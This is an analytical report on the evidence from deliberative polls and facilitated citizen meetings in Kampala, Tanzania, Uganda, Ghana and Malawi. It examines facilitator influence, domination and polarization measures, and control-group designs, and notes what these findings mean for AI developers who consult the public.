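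Two observers timed everyone who spoke. Most participants talked for between two and ten minutes in total. Men spoke for about two minutes longer than women, and native speakers of Luganda, the main local language, spoke for about 50 seconds longer than others. Men and native speakers also made more comments without a prompt from the facilitator. The gap between men and women was large even though groups were small, facilitators had experience and the subjects were familiar.

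The next table shows the facilitator effect on each topic. The last column gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if facilitators had no effect.

| Topic | R² | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How locally to report spending | 21% | 9% | 0.017 |
| How to communicate with residents | 43% | 35% | Below 0.001 |
| Growth or equality | 25% | 14% | 0.001 |
| Fees and taxes | 24% | 13% | 0.003 |
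| Who should monitor the charter | 10% | Below zero | 0.820 |
| Whether the authority is going in the right direction | 23% | 12% | 0.006 |

Facilitators had no measurable effect on the decision about who should do the monitoring. Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) report in *Kampala Citizens' Charter* that 84% of meetings wanted someone outside the authority to do it, and large majorities of every social group agreed. A facilitator has less room to change the result when most of the group already agrees.

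Bosancianu, Humphreys and Garcia-Hernandez (2023) later revised their estimate of the facilitators' share to between 10% and 25% in *Three Facets of Political Inequality*. A presentation from their research group, IPI's *NFS check in. Sept 2024* (2024), puts it at about 20% and calls this relatively weak. By the reasoning behind R², however, a 20% share means that facilitators could overturn at least a fifth of the decisions they disliked, and about 45% if q and α were both one half.

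These figures are still provisional. IPI listed the Kampala project as unfinished, and *The Kampala Citizen Charter* (Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys, 2025) lists no journal article on the experiment.

The versions also differ on which groups are easiest to influence. In the 2020 version, facilitators seemed to matter more in better-off neighbourhoods on most topics. In the 2023 version, their opinions mattered no more in poor neighbourhoods than in better-off ones. In the 2024 presentation, their effect on one topic, communication, disappeared in better-off neighbourhoods. A developer should not assume from this experiment that facilitators can't influence educated groups or that they can easily influence poor ones.

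### When the facilitator works for the city

Meetings led by officials were more favourable to the authority than those led by neutral facilitators. Eight of the 15 officials reported that every group they led thought the authority was going in the right direction. Only one of the ten neutral facilitators reported this, and that person led a single meeting. Approval averaged 16 percentage points higher in officials' meetings, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

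Bosancianu and colleagues note that people may have been reluctant to criticise the authority in front of its staff, so officials need not have manipulated anyone. The officials may also have described a mixed discussion as approval. The meeting results alone do not show which explanation is correct.

On the charter itself, the 2020 paper found that groups led by officials and groups led by neutral facilitators differed on two of the five topics. The odds of choosing higher fees over lower ones were about four times as high in officials' groups, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to about 15 times. Officials' groups were also more likely to favour communication through social media, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 2023 version found a clear difference on only one topic.

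*Representative outcomes through citizen consultative meetings*, a policy brief by Humphreys, Bosancianu and colleagues (2020), concludes that results would be largely similar whether the authority or an outside organisation ran the meetings. But the experiment was a weak test of this, because the officials who led meetings were local administrators whose opinions on the charter were close to those of the neutral facilitators. The staff who disagreed with residents worked at the authority's central office and did not lead meetings. Facilitators with a strong interest in a particular answer might have had more effect.

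AI developers have this kind of interest in some questions. If a company's employees led a discussion about whether the company should collect more user data, participants would be in much the same position as Kampala residents judging the authority in front of an official. An independent facilitator would be safer for any question about the developer itself.

### Who got their way

Men and native Luganda speakers talked more in Kampala, but there is little evidence that they got more of the decisions they wanted. The researchers compared each person's answers in the first survey with what the meeting later decided. Wealthier people were more likely to get their way on monitoring and fees, but less likely to do so on reporting and communication. No group did better across all topics.

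Bosancianu and colleagues use a simple model to explain how unequal talk can lead to equal results. Two people each choose how much effort to put into moving a policy from 0. Each unit of effort moves the policy by 1 for the first person and by 0.5 for the second. If both want the policy at 0.5, the first puts in about 0.22 and the second about 0.11, and the policy ends up at about 0.28. The first person did twice as much, but both are equally far from what they wanted, and the quieter one has benefited from the other's effort.

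Something similar may have happened in Kampala. Men and women had different preferences on only two of the five topics, and native Luganda speakers differed from others on only one. When the people who talk most want the same things as everyone else, their extra talking does little harm. Men and women in the Malawian forest experiment also agreed on policy. Neither study shows what would happen on a subject that divides men and women, such as whether a chatbot should tell a teenage girl how to get contraception.

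Bosancianu and colleagues suggest that facilitators may also have stopped men from dominating the decisions, which would make some of the facilitator effect useful, but they describe the evidence for this as limited. They were also puzzled that neither facilitators' nor participants' opinions seemed to explain most results.

Software also searched for the traits that best predicted each decision. The facilitator's age was among the top four predictors for every topic except monitoring. But there were only 25 facilitators, so age may just have helped the software tell them apart. This result therefore doesn't show that older facilitators lead groups to different conclusions.

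The study found little sign that officials favoured one kind of resident. The 2020 paper's abstract reports suggestive evidence that they responded more to men and to Luganda speakers, but its combined results for all five topics do not support this. Compared with neutral facilitators, officials raised men's chance of getting their way relative to women's by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The margin for a single topic is at least 12 points, so the study could have missed moderate favouritism on individual topics.

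Attending did not help people get their way either. Residents who stayed at home were about as likely to agree with their meeting's decision as those who attended. According to the policy brief, decisions were, on average, close to what people had wanted in the first survey. These findings ease concerns about bias, but Bosancianu and colleagues ask whether the city could have learned as much from a survey. An hour's discussion with no balanced briefing may have been too little to change many opinions.

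### Neutral training and confidential answers

The Kampala results weaken the reply that Fishkin and colleagues made about São Tomé but do not refute it. Facilitators still affected the outcome when researchers began with a random sample and gave half the meetings a facilitator trained to be neutral. However, the percentages in the table combine the results for officials and neutral facilitators, so they do not show how well the training worked.

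Some signs suggest that it did not remove the effect. Officials and neutral facilitators got almost the same average results on reporting and on growth or equality, yet individual facilitators still accounted for 9% and 14% of the variation, respectively. Facilitators with the same employer must therefore have differed in their results, though possibly only the officials did. Bosancianu and colleagues say that facilitators, particularly the IPA ones, also mattered on the question of whether the authority was going in the right direction.

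The way the meetings recorded decisions is a better reason not to apply these results directly to deliberative polls. A Kampala facilitator who misjudged a group's mood, or wrote down the loudest opinion, would have changed the result without changing anyone's mind. Humphreys and colleagues had already suggested that future experiments should separate the jobs of leading a discussion and reporting it. An experiment could do this by also giving participants a confidential survey, then comparing the facilitator effect on the survey answers with the effect on the reported decisions.

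Deliberative polls use only participants' confidential answers, and researchers found no facilitator effects in one held in Tanzania. But a facilitator who persuades people will still change what they write in private. How much this matters depends on whether facilitators all push in the same direction.

If moderators push in different directions, much of their influence cancels out. In the earlier example, 200 participants' changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2 points, which gave a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If those participants met in 15 groups, each with its own moderator, and moderators accounted for 5% of the variation in people's changes of opinion, the margin would grow to about 0.35 points. At 20%, it would grow to about 0.5. This would make the poll less precise but not biased. The 20% is only an illustration, because the Kampala figures describe variation in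 group decisions, not in individual answers.

If moderators all push participants in the same direction, their influence won't cancel out across groups, and adding more groups won't help. This could easily happen in a city like Tamale, where all the moderators were graduate students and had far more schooling than most participants. The best precaution is to recruit moderators from different backgrounds and ask for their opinions beforehand, as the researchers in Kampala did. Organisers can then check whether groups moved toward their moderators' opinions.

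If one set of moderators works in Kenya and another in India, the moderators could cause a difference between the two countries' results. Humphreys and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes correct for this. The correction requires some moderators to have led groups in both places, which is difficult when the participants speak different languages.

### Software in place of a facilitator

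Some online deliberative polls have no human moderators. Stanford's platform uses software to queue speakers, limit the length of each turn, prompt quiet members and move the group through its agenda. Running the software for an extra group costs little, which makes it attractive for a poll with hundreds of groups in many countries.

Such software cannot laugh at a participant, and nobody has to worry about offending the official in the chair. It also applies the same rules to every group, so differences between facilitators disappear. But R² would then be zero by design, even if the software influenced everyone. For example, an agenda that always puts the benefits of medical chatbots before the risks might make every group more favourable to the chatbots. Organisers could detect this only by varying the software, for instance by reversing the order in half the groups.

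Time limits could help narrow the gap between men and women in Kampala, which a queue alone could not do. But short turns may disadvantage people speaking a second language who need more time to make the same point.

Language models can take over more of the facilitator's job, including summarising the discussion. In the British experiments with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants preferred its summaries to those of human mediators. That is an advantage, but people can like a summary that leaves out a minority's objection, especially if they are in the majority. The participants were also writing in English. Software that summarises a spoken discussion in Luganda must first transcribe it, and its mistakes might mostly affect people with strong accents or those who mix languages, as many people in Kampala do.

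A convincing comparison would randomly assign groups in the same city to a human moderator or to software, both working in the local language. Researchers would then compare how long each kind of participant spoke and how their confidential answers changed. Asking participants whether they liked the moderator would not be enough, because people may be happy with a moderator who has steered them. In Kampala, the participants least satisfied with the decisions tended to be the more advantaged, even though they had spoken more.

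## Whether advantaged participants pull others toward their views

In the Ugandan, Ghanaian and Malawian polls, discussion groups moved toward their male members' initial opinions in no more than half of cases. The organisers concluded that neither men nor better-educated participants had dominated. Widespread domination would usually have produced higher figures. But the measure depends on men's and women's initial opinions as well as on who influenced whom, so the figure can be low when nobody yielded, or even when women yielded to men.

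### Three measures of how a group's opinions change

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define three measures for one group on one issue. Let m₁ and m₂ be the group's average answers before and after deliberation, and s₁ and s₂ the corresponding standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are.

Convergence = s₁ − s₂

Polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S

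Domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R

S is +1 if the group's average began above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it began below. R is +1 if the advantaged members' average began above the whole group's and −1 if it began below.

Suppose a group rates a proposal from 0 to 10. Its average rises from 6 to 6.5, its standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.6, and the men's average was 7 at the start. Convergence is 0.4, the fall in the standard deviation. Polarization is 0.5 because the group's average moved away from the midpoint of 5, and domination by men is also 0.5 because it moved toward the men's starting average. If the men had started at 5, domination would be −0.5 because the group would have moved away from their starting average.

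The sign of the domination score depends only on the direction of the change. If a group's men start at 6 and the group as a whole moves from 7 to 3, the score is positive, even though the group ends up further from the men's starting view.

Researchers usually treat each group's discussion of each issue as one case, then report the share of cases with a positive score. In Bududa, 14 groups discussed 36 proposals, which gave 504 cases.

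| Poll | Groups | Moved toward men | Toward the better educated | Toward older people | Polarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa, Uganda | 14 | 21% | 24% | 47% | 54% |
| Butaleja, Uganda | 15 | 25% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| Tamale, Ghana | 15 | 43% | 54% | 51% | Not given |
| Nsanje, Malawi | 24 | 49% | 40% | Not given | 52% |
| Luskin and colleagues' 21 polls | 372 | 46% | 45% | Not given | 45% |

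The Tamale figures combine the 40 proposals into 19 indices. The fractions Chirawurah and colleagues report imply that the comparison by education covers at most 12 of the 15 groups, perhaps because the other groups had no one classed as better educated.

Ahuja also measured whether opinions converged in Malawi. In all 24 groups, opinions became slightly more spread out on average, so the discussions did not push people into agreement.

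### Why a rate near half counts as good news

Fishkin and colleagues argue that if privileged participants had imposed their views, groups would have moved mostly toward those views. They reason similarly about polarization. Under the "law of group polarization" proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a group whose members mostly lean one way moves further that way, because members hear more arguments for that side and feel pressure to conform. In a Colorado experiment that Fishkin and colleagues cite, groups polarized in 80% of cases in Boulder and 93% in Colorado Springs. The Ugandan rates were far lower, at 54% and 51%.

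Luskin and colleagues treat rates of convergence, polarization and domination near 50% as a sign that participants were mostly considering the merits. They reason that social pressure should push these rates well above 50%. Weighing arguments should not consistently push them up, because the better argument may lead toward the advantaged members' initial view or away from it.

Deliberation would pass this test even if people ignored the discussion and changed their answers at random, because about half of groups would still move toward the men's views. Luskin and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that opinions in their polls changed a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average person's answer moved by 0.203 and the average group's by 0.092. By a rough calculation, random individual changes of that size would move the average of a 15-person group by only about 0.05, so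 much of the groups' movement was probably not random.

The same defence does not work for Malawi, where Ahuja found very little change of opinion. Women there spoke less than their share in nearly every group where this could be measured. The groups did not drift toward men's views, which is reassuring, but the rates of movement toward those views would also be near half if the discussions had influenced nobody.

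The Ugandan results have the opposite problem, because groups moved toward the men's opening views only 21% of the time, far below half. Even if only Bududa's 36 proposals counted as independent tests, chance would rarely move the rate more than 17 points from 50%, so something else moved these groups away from the men's views. Fishkin and colleagues are right that the men did not dominate, but the result also doesn't match the even split that Luskin and colleagues' theory predicts.

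### The 21 polls, mostly in rich countries

Luskin and colleagues analysed 2,601 cases from 21 polls held between 1994 and 2009. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States, five in Britain and two across the European Union. The other three were in Australia, Bulgaria and Zeguo, a Chinese township. The article's text gives the number of groups as 372, but the groups listed in its table of polls add up to 397.

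Opinions converged in 59.5% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. If two people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale toward the average, the group would converge slightly more than that. Polarization averaged −0.022, which means groups moved slightly toward the midpoint.

The average domination score was also close to zero. It was slightly positive, at 0.008, even though only 46% of cases moved toward men's views, because the moves toward their views were larger on average than the moves away. The difference is trivial here, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. In another poll, however, a few large moves toward men's views could outweigh many small moves away from them, and a rate like those from Uganda and Ghana would not reveal it.

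In the study, women moved 0.027 toward men's opening views, while men moved 0.033 toward women's. Better-educated participants moved 0.057 toward the less educated, who moved only 0.023 toward them. Some of this convergence may be due to chance, because a handful of people who happen to give unusually high answers in one survey tend to give more ordinary ones in the next.

One result looks more like unequal influence. Luskin and colleagues compared participants who were male, better educated and richer with everyone else, and found that the others moved 0.066 toward this group, while it moved only 0.031 toward them. About four fifths of participants lacked at least one of the three advantages, so these movements should give a domination score of about +0.05, but the reported average for the same comparison is −0.015. According to a note to the table, the groups' make-up varied, but that variation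 would have to account for a large gap.

Luskin and colleagues report that results outside the English-speaking democracies differed only trivially from the rest. This is useful evidence, but of the 21 polls, only those in Bulgaria and Zeguo covered a single place that was not rich, and none was in Africa. Fishkin is also a co-author of this study.

### When everyone's rating rises

Suppose five men and five women rate a plan for more village clinics from 0 to 10. The men begin at 6 and the women at 8. A persuasive briefing then raises everyone's rating by one point. The group's average rises from 7 to 8, one point further from the men's opening view, so the score for domination by men is −1. But the gap between men and women is still two points, and neither group has yielded to the other.

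The second row below adds some deference. After the general rise, the women move down 0.6 of a point to agree more closely with the men. In the third row, the men start higher and nobody defers.

| What happens | Men | Women | Group | Domination | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rises by 1 | 6 → 7 | 8 → 9 | 7 → 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Everyone rises by 1, women give up 0.6 | 6 → 7 | 8 → 8.4 | 7 → 7.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
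| Everyone rises by 1, men begin higher | 8 → 9 | 6 → 7 | 7 → 8 | +1 | 0 |

The usual score is negative in the one group where women deferred to men, and positive in a group where nobody did.

The last column uses a different measure, which Luskin and colleagues discuss but do not adopt:

Alternative score = ½ × (|d| − |a|) × Q

Here d and a are the changes in the disadvantaged and advantaged members' averages. Q is +1 if the disadvantaged moved toward the advantaged members' opening view, and −1 if they moved away from it. When everyone moves by the same amount, the score is zero. Luskin and colleagues prefer the usual measure because they want to know how the whole group's opinion changed. The usual measure suits that purpose, but it does not show which group moved toward the other.

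Even the alternative can mislead. If the women in the second row moved 1.2 points instead of 0.6, they would end at 7.8 and the score would fall to −0.4, even though they had deferred more.

In Tamale, 39 of the 40 average ratings rose. If every group's rating had risen on every index, the 43% for men would be the share of cases in which men began above their group's average, and would not measure influence. The groups were probably not that uniform, but much of the figure may still reflect where people started. All 40 ratings also began above the midpoint, so by the formula the sample as a whole polarized on 39 of them. Polarization is not among Chirawurah and colleagues' nine criteria, and a convincing video about cholera could have caused it without any group pressure.

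A general rise in ratings does not fit the 54% polarization rate in Bududa, even though all 15 changes that Fishkin and colleagues list there were rises. Participants began above the midpoint on 14 of those 15 proposals, and a rise from above the midpoint counts as polarization. If most groups began above it on most proposals, the 54% rate means that ratings rose in only a little over half of cases. A general rise cannot then explain a rate as low as 21%.

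For the rate to be this low, men must have started below their group's average mostly where ratings rose, and above it mostly where ratings fell, so women already leaned the way the groups later moved. The briefing may have led everyone that way, or the women may have persuaded the men despite being outnumbered. The same question arises in Butaleja, where the rate was 25% and some ratings rose while others fell. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that people were learning from one another. That is possible, but they may all have been learning from the same video, and the rates don't show which happened.

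Random assignment to groups allows a better test. Suppose chance puts men who start at 8 in one group and men who start at 5 in another, while the women in both start at 6. If the women in the first group finish higher, and this pattern holds across many such pairs, the men probably influenced them. A briefing that raises everyone's rating would do so in both groups, so it wouldn't explain the difference between them. The test needs many groups because chance differences between them are usually small. An online poll about AI with hundreds of groups would therefore be much more suitable than a district poll with 15.

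Asking about trade-offs would also reduce the problem, because general enthusiasm would not always push the answers up.

### What an average can hide

Ahuja's 49% for men is an average over 63 questions, and the figures for single questions range from 25% to 79%. The highest figure is for the question of whether beating drums is an effective flood warning. The second highest, 75%, is for whether most people in the participant's village do not want to relocate.

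With 24 groups, results vary a lot by chance. If every group tossed a coin, about two thirds of the questions would fall within 10 points of 50%, and on average about 0.7 of the 63 questions would reach 75%. Two did, so I would not conclude much from the result on drums. Ahuja also found that men did no better on subjects such as family planning than on flood warnings.

Polarization rates vary too much between questions for chance to be a good explanation. At least three quarters of the groups polarized on seven questions, when chance would predict 0.7 such questions. The rate was 92% for the economic value of the river and 83% for whether most villagers oppose relocation. This may reflect information that every group received rather than pressure within groups. Still, the 52% average does not show how consistently groups moved on a belief central to the dispute.

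Opinion changes can also cancel out within a group. If five people move from 3 to 7 and five others move from 7 to 3, everyone has reversed their opinion, but the average and the spread are unchanged and all three measures are zero. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and concludes that standard polarization metrics may miss the complex patterns that result.

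The choice of traits also matters. The Ugandan and Ghanaian analyses compare people by sex, education and age. Ahuja uses landownership in place of income and also checks whether lowland or upland residents dominated, finding an average effect near zero for both. None of these comparisons covers chiefly rank, ethnicity or political party.

If a chief's brother sat in one of the groups and the others followed him on every issue, but he sided with the other men on only half of them, the group's rate of moving toward men's views could still be 50%. A comparison by age or schooling could miss his influence in the same way.

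Broad categories weaken the test even for the traits it includes. Luskin and colleagues divide each sample at its median level of education. Most participants in Bududa had no schooling beyond primary level, so the same rule would group some people who had only a few years of primary school with a secondary school teacher. If only the teacher had influence, averaging them together would hide much of it.

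In a deliberation about AI, the important advantage may be having used a chatbot. If only one person in a group of 15 had used one, that person could describe what it does and nobody else could challenge the description. A developer could ask about chatbot use in the first survey. To find advantages it had not thought of, it could also ask participants privately at the end who had been most influential, as researchers did in the Malawian forest experiment. It could then check whether groups had moved toward those people's initial answers.

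## Whether the results match informed local preferences

Nobody can observe what a whole population would think if it were informed, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The best evidence comes from a 2015 experiment in Tanzania, where two days of deliberation changed people's opinions on several questions about natural gas but a video alone changed none. Results from two Ugandan districts fit local conditions, but those polls had no reported control group. In Malawi, people living in a flood zone still rejected relocation after deliberating, for disputed reasons.

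### What researchers can check

Grillos, who ran a laboratory experiment with 570 people in Nairobi, points out that earlier work had shown that deliberation changes opinions but had little to say about whether the resulting decisions were any good. That is difficult to assess in the field. Researchers can at least check whether the changes look like the result of informed thought:

- People who deliberate change more than a control group does.
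- They change more than people who receive only the information. Otherwise a leaflet would do.
- A second poll of the same population gets similar results.
- The new opinions last after people go home.
- People's reasons fit the facts of the place where they live.

A slanted briefing could pass the first four tests. If it left out a serious drawback, it would mislead every new sample in the same way, and people might stay misled for years. An outsider could detect the omission only by examining participants' reasons and identifying what nobody had told them.

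### The experiment in Tanzania

Tanzania discovered gas reserves off its southern coast in 2010. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) tested how deliberation affected what citizens wanted to do with the gas and the money from it. At the time of the experiment, the reserves were worth roughly 15 times the country's annual GDP.

1. Interviewers surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks across 20 randomly chosen districts. Everyone received a free mobile phone for later interviews.
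2. In half of these places, the researchers did nothing more. The roughly 1,000 people there served as the control group.
3. In the other half, survey teams showed seven out of ten respondents, 702 people in all, a 30-minute video with arguments for and against each policy.
4. The researchers invited 401 of these 702 to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, and 370 went. They met in 25 groups, which the organisers reshuffled halfway through, and questioned panels of experts.
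5. Interviewers phoned the whole sample again between May and July, one to three months after the event, and reached 1,857 people (93%).

Treatments were assigned at random, so the groups should have differed only by chance beforehand. The next table shows how far each treatment moved average opinion compared with the control group, in standard deviations. A change of 0.27 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 61st percentile.

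| Topic | Video and deliberation | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Saving the revenue | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Paying revenue to citizens in cash | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Spending on social services over infrastructure | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Transparency and oversight | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.33 | +0.13 |

*Tanzania Poll Results*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, the think tank that led the study, reports that 62% of the control group preferred selling gas for revenue to using it for cheap electricity, compared with 65% of those who only saw the video and 76% of the deliberation group. Support for spending on services such as health and education over infrastructure was 61% without deliberation and 71% with it.

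Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its tables support. According to the abstract, deliberation reinforced the preference for rapid spending and increased support for limits on borrowing, but both effects were close to zero. In the text, the effect on social services is given as about 0.3, more than twice the figure in the table.

The result on transparency is weaker than the others because its margin of error just includes zero. It also seems to have come almost entirely from men, whose support rose by about 0.4 standard deviations more than women's. If half the participants were women, women's support did not rise at all. An average can therefore misrepresent what informed women want, even when men have not influenced their views.

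Question wording also mattered. Most people chose revenue over cheap electricity, but when asked only whether the gas should be used to make fuel cheaper, they tended to agree, even after deliberating.

### What would have changed anyway

Without a control group, it is easy to overstate the effect of deliberation. In Tanzania, people in the deliberation group moved about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale toward spending the money now instead of saving it, but the control group moved about 0.8 points in the same direction.

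Similarly, support for international oversight of the gas revenue rose by about 1.2 points in the deliberation group and 0.8 in the control group, so roughly two thirds of the increase would have happened without deliberation. News about the gas may have changed people's minds, and the switch from home to phone interviews may have changed how everyone answered.

People the interviewers could not reach are unlikely to explain the main results. Even allowing for extreme differences between them and those interviewed, Sandefur and colleagues estimate that deliberation raised support for selling gas by at least 0.21 standard deviations. Participants' neighbours did not measurably change their opinions, which makes the comparison more reliable but also means that the wider village remained as uninformed as before.

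### Was it the discussion?

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, changed people's opinions. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the people who deliberated also received more information. They watched the video a second time at the event, according to *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018), a report for the study's funder. They then had two days to question experts. The video-only group had watched the video once, on a laptop in the village, and had longer to forget it before the final survey.

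The two groups also seem to have differed in how much they learned. Deliberation raised knowledge scores by 0.33 standard deviations, and the video alone raised them by 0.13. The paper's text describes these gains as statistically indistinguishable, but the gap seems too large to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that the whole event had effects that a single video did not. To isolate the effect of the small-group discussions, researchers would need another group that watched the video twice and questioned the experts but never met in small groups. The result would matter to an AI developer deciding what to pay for, since a conversation on a video call is much cheaper to organise than a panel of opposing experts in every language.

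### Learning from experts or deferring to them

Sandefur and colleagues describe many of the changes as moves toward orthodox economics. Economists generally dislike fuel subsidies because they are expensive and, in poor countries, much of the benefit goes to people with cars and generators. Participants may have learned this and found it convincing. They may also have assumed the well-dressed people on stage knew best.

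Some results suggest that participants did not simply defer to outside organizations. The International Monetary Fund traditionally advised saving much of the revenue, but deliberation did not increase support for saving. The Center for Global Development had taken an interest in paying oil revenue to citizens in cash, but participants turned against the idea.

The researchers also surveyed an elite sample of 124 people from government, universities, NGOs and development banks. Both samples answered eight of the same questions, and deliberation changed citizens' opinions on five of them, at least at the 10% significance level. Citizens moved toward the elite's opinions on cash transfers and personal savings accounts, but away from the elite's opinions on selling gas, spending on services and international oversight. They also did not consistently adopt the opinions of wealthier citizens,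 who had initially been less favourable to both cash payments and selling gas.

Deference is hardest to rule out for cash payments. Politicians from all three major parties approved the video's script, and both main opposition parties supported some version of the payments. But Birdsall and colleagues list ten experts as panellists, of whom four came from the president's office, the central bank or the ruling party, and none is listed under an opposition party. Participants may have heard the case against cash from people with more authority than those who made the case for it.

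Researchers could test whether participants defer to panellists by asking the panellists to complete the questionnaire before the event and assigning different panels to different groups. If participants' answers followed those of whichever panel they met, they were probably deferring.

Agreement with economists would not be enough to show that the results match informed preferences. A family that needs a clinic now can understand the argument for saving and still want the clinic. Participants felt free to reject the advice, which counts in the poll's favour.

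### Facilitators and fellow participants

Unlike the Ugandan polls, the Tanzanian one also surveyed its facilitators. A one-point difference in a facilitator's initial opinion was associated with a difference of only 0.02 points in participants' final answers, with a margin of error of about 0.05. There were no statistically significant differences between groups overall. These results are much better evidence of neutrality than a facilitator's own assurance.

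Facilitators and note-takers also summarized each group's views. Sandefur and colleagues write that neither kind of summary was related to the facilitator's own opinion, but their table shows a significant negative relationship for one of them. That summary leaned away from the facilitator's opinion after controlling for what participants thought. The paper is inconsistent about whether facilitators or note-takers wrote this summary. It did not affect the poll's results, which came only from participants' own answers.

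Because it was random who met whom, the researchers could also check whether participants who met men with more favourable opinions ended up more favourable themselves. They found no significant influence from the initial opinions of men, richer participants or better-educated ones. But the margin of error for men's influence was 0.24 to 0.31 points, depending on the topic, for every one-point difference in the men's initial opinions. The test therefore rules out strong domination but not moderate domination.

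### Changes of opinion in Uganda

Participants in Bududa and Butaleja rated the same 36 proposals before and after deliberation. Fishkin and colleagues report these changes in the share who considered a proposal important:

| Proposal | District | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban settlement in high-risk areas | Butaleja | 46% | 67% |
| Send flood warnings by text message | Butaleja | 60% | 42% |
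| Sound flood warnings with sirens | Butaleja | 79% | 92% |
| Ban settlement in high-risk areas | Bududa | 76% | 85% |
| Raise funds for local disaster committees | Bududa | 58% | 79% |
| Have communities clear silt from riverbeds | Bududa | 52% | 64% |

The results on warnings are the most persuasive. Support fell for text messages and rose for sirens, which general enthusiasm after a pleasant weekend would not explain. Phone signals and electricity were unreliable, so a text message might never arrive, while a siren does not depend on anyone's phone. News between the surveys could have changed these opinions, and there was apparently no control group to rule this out, but it seems an unlikely reason for this shift.

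Participants also wanted small clinics and one-classroom schools in remote villages, while district officials had been merging them into larger, better-equipped ones. Young children could not walk to the larger schools, and parents worried that girls might be sexually assaulted on the way. An outside expert comparing the quality of schools could easily miss these reasons.

But researchers can easily find a good local reason after seeing a result. If support for text messages had risen, they might have said that people had realised how quickly a message can reach a scattered village. Support for communities clearing silt themselves fell in Butaleja, supposedly because participants had realised how much work it took, but rose in Bududa. Perhaps the rivers in Bududa are easier to clear, or the discussions there may have gone differently. A second poll in each district, with a new sample, would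 help to show which.

Fishkin and colleagues count eleven significant changes in each district, but one in Bududa narrowly misses the 5% level (p = 0.053) and one in Butaleja clearly misses it (p = 0.091). That leaves ten in each, including one in Butaleja on an extra question about roads and bridges. Ten is still far more than the two or so that chance alone would produce in each district with 36 proposals.

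A stricter test divides the 5% threshold by the number of proposals, so a change passes only if its p-value is below about 0.0014. Butaleja's changes on resettlement and text messages easily pass, as do the falls in support for communities maintaining their own water channels and for bridges over roads. In Bududa, only the change on funds for disaster committees clearly passes, although the one on settlement probably does too. Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

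### Why 208 people can count as 91

These significance tests assume that each person's answer is a separate piece of evidence, which may not be true after two days in the same group. If one member describes how a siren saved a family, fourteen others hear the story and may all change their minds because of it.

The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of people per discussion group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. The Tamale poll had 208 participants in 15 groups, or about 13.9 per group. If ρ were 0.1, the effective sample size would be 208 / (1 + 12.9 × 0.1), or about 91, and the margin of error would be about 50% larger than if all 208 people had answered independently.

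Adding people to the same groups does little to increase the effective sample size. With 15 groups and a ρ of 0.1, it could not exceed 150, however large the groups were. Dividing the original 208 people into 40 groups would raise it from 91 to about 146. An organiser who can afford more moderators may therefore learn more from adding groups than from adding participants.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it would make a large difference to the results in Uganda. A change would need an ordinary p-value below about 0.003 to remain significant at the 5% level. Only four of the ten significant changes in each district, Bududa and Butaleja, would clearly remain so. Changes on resettlement and text messages would be among them.

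The main Tanzanian results are more robust. Sandefur and colleagues allowed for similarities between people from the same village but not between members of the same discussion group. If the correlation within discussion groups (ρ) were 0.1, their standard errors would grow by at most about 54%. The effects on views about selling gas, cash payments and social services would remain significant, while the effect on views about transparency would become even less certain. ρ may well be smaller, since they found no significant differences between groups.

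### Refusal to relocate in Malawi

In Nsanje, people in the flood-prone lowland became slightly more favourable to several relocation proposals, but their average rating for each stayed below 5 out of 10. Across both areas, the most popular relocation proposal let lowlanders move but keep farming their old land, and its rating rose only from 5.04 to 5.72, according to *A Deliberative Rural Community Consultation to Assess Support for Flood Risk Management*.

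One explanation for the lack of change is that lowlanders were already well informed and knew what they wanted. They had lived with floods for years, so they may have learned little from a 15-minute video. One said that "we were born there and our parents have died there", and added that the soil was very fertile and that people could see the river rising and leave in time.

Distrust of the government is another possible explanation. People who expect officials to break their promises have good reason to reject even an attractive relocation plan. Ahuja found this distrust in almost all the groups. One participant doubted that the government would build the promised hospitals and schools, but added that "even if this happened we would not relocate", which suggests that distrust was not the only objection.

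It is unclear from the surveys how much people distrusted the government. The 2022 study concludes that trust in government was high, while Ahuja reports that answers to the trust questions stayed around 5 out of 10. People may also have been reluctant to criticise the government in a survey, especially if they thought doing so might affect the help they received.

The deliberation may also have failed. The discussions about relocation included threats and insults, and women spoke less than their share. But participants changed their minds about other proposals. Support for giving lowlanders temporary access to upland plots during floods rose by 1.36 points overall and by 1.61 points among the upland residents who would have to make room for them, which suggests that the deliberation did not fail completely.

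A settled preference for staying seems the best explanation, because lowlanders favoured measures that would make it safer to stay. Still, they may not have judged the danger accurately. The 2022 study describes their average score of 6.85 out of 10 as a moderately high perception of risk from the river, but in the questionnaire that Ahuja prints, 0 meant extremely risky and 10 extremely safe. On that scale, lowlanders thought the river was fairly safe, the opposite of what the study reports. If they were underestimating the danger, their refusal was less informed than it looks.

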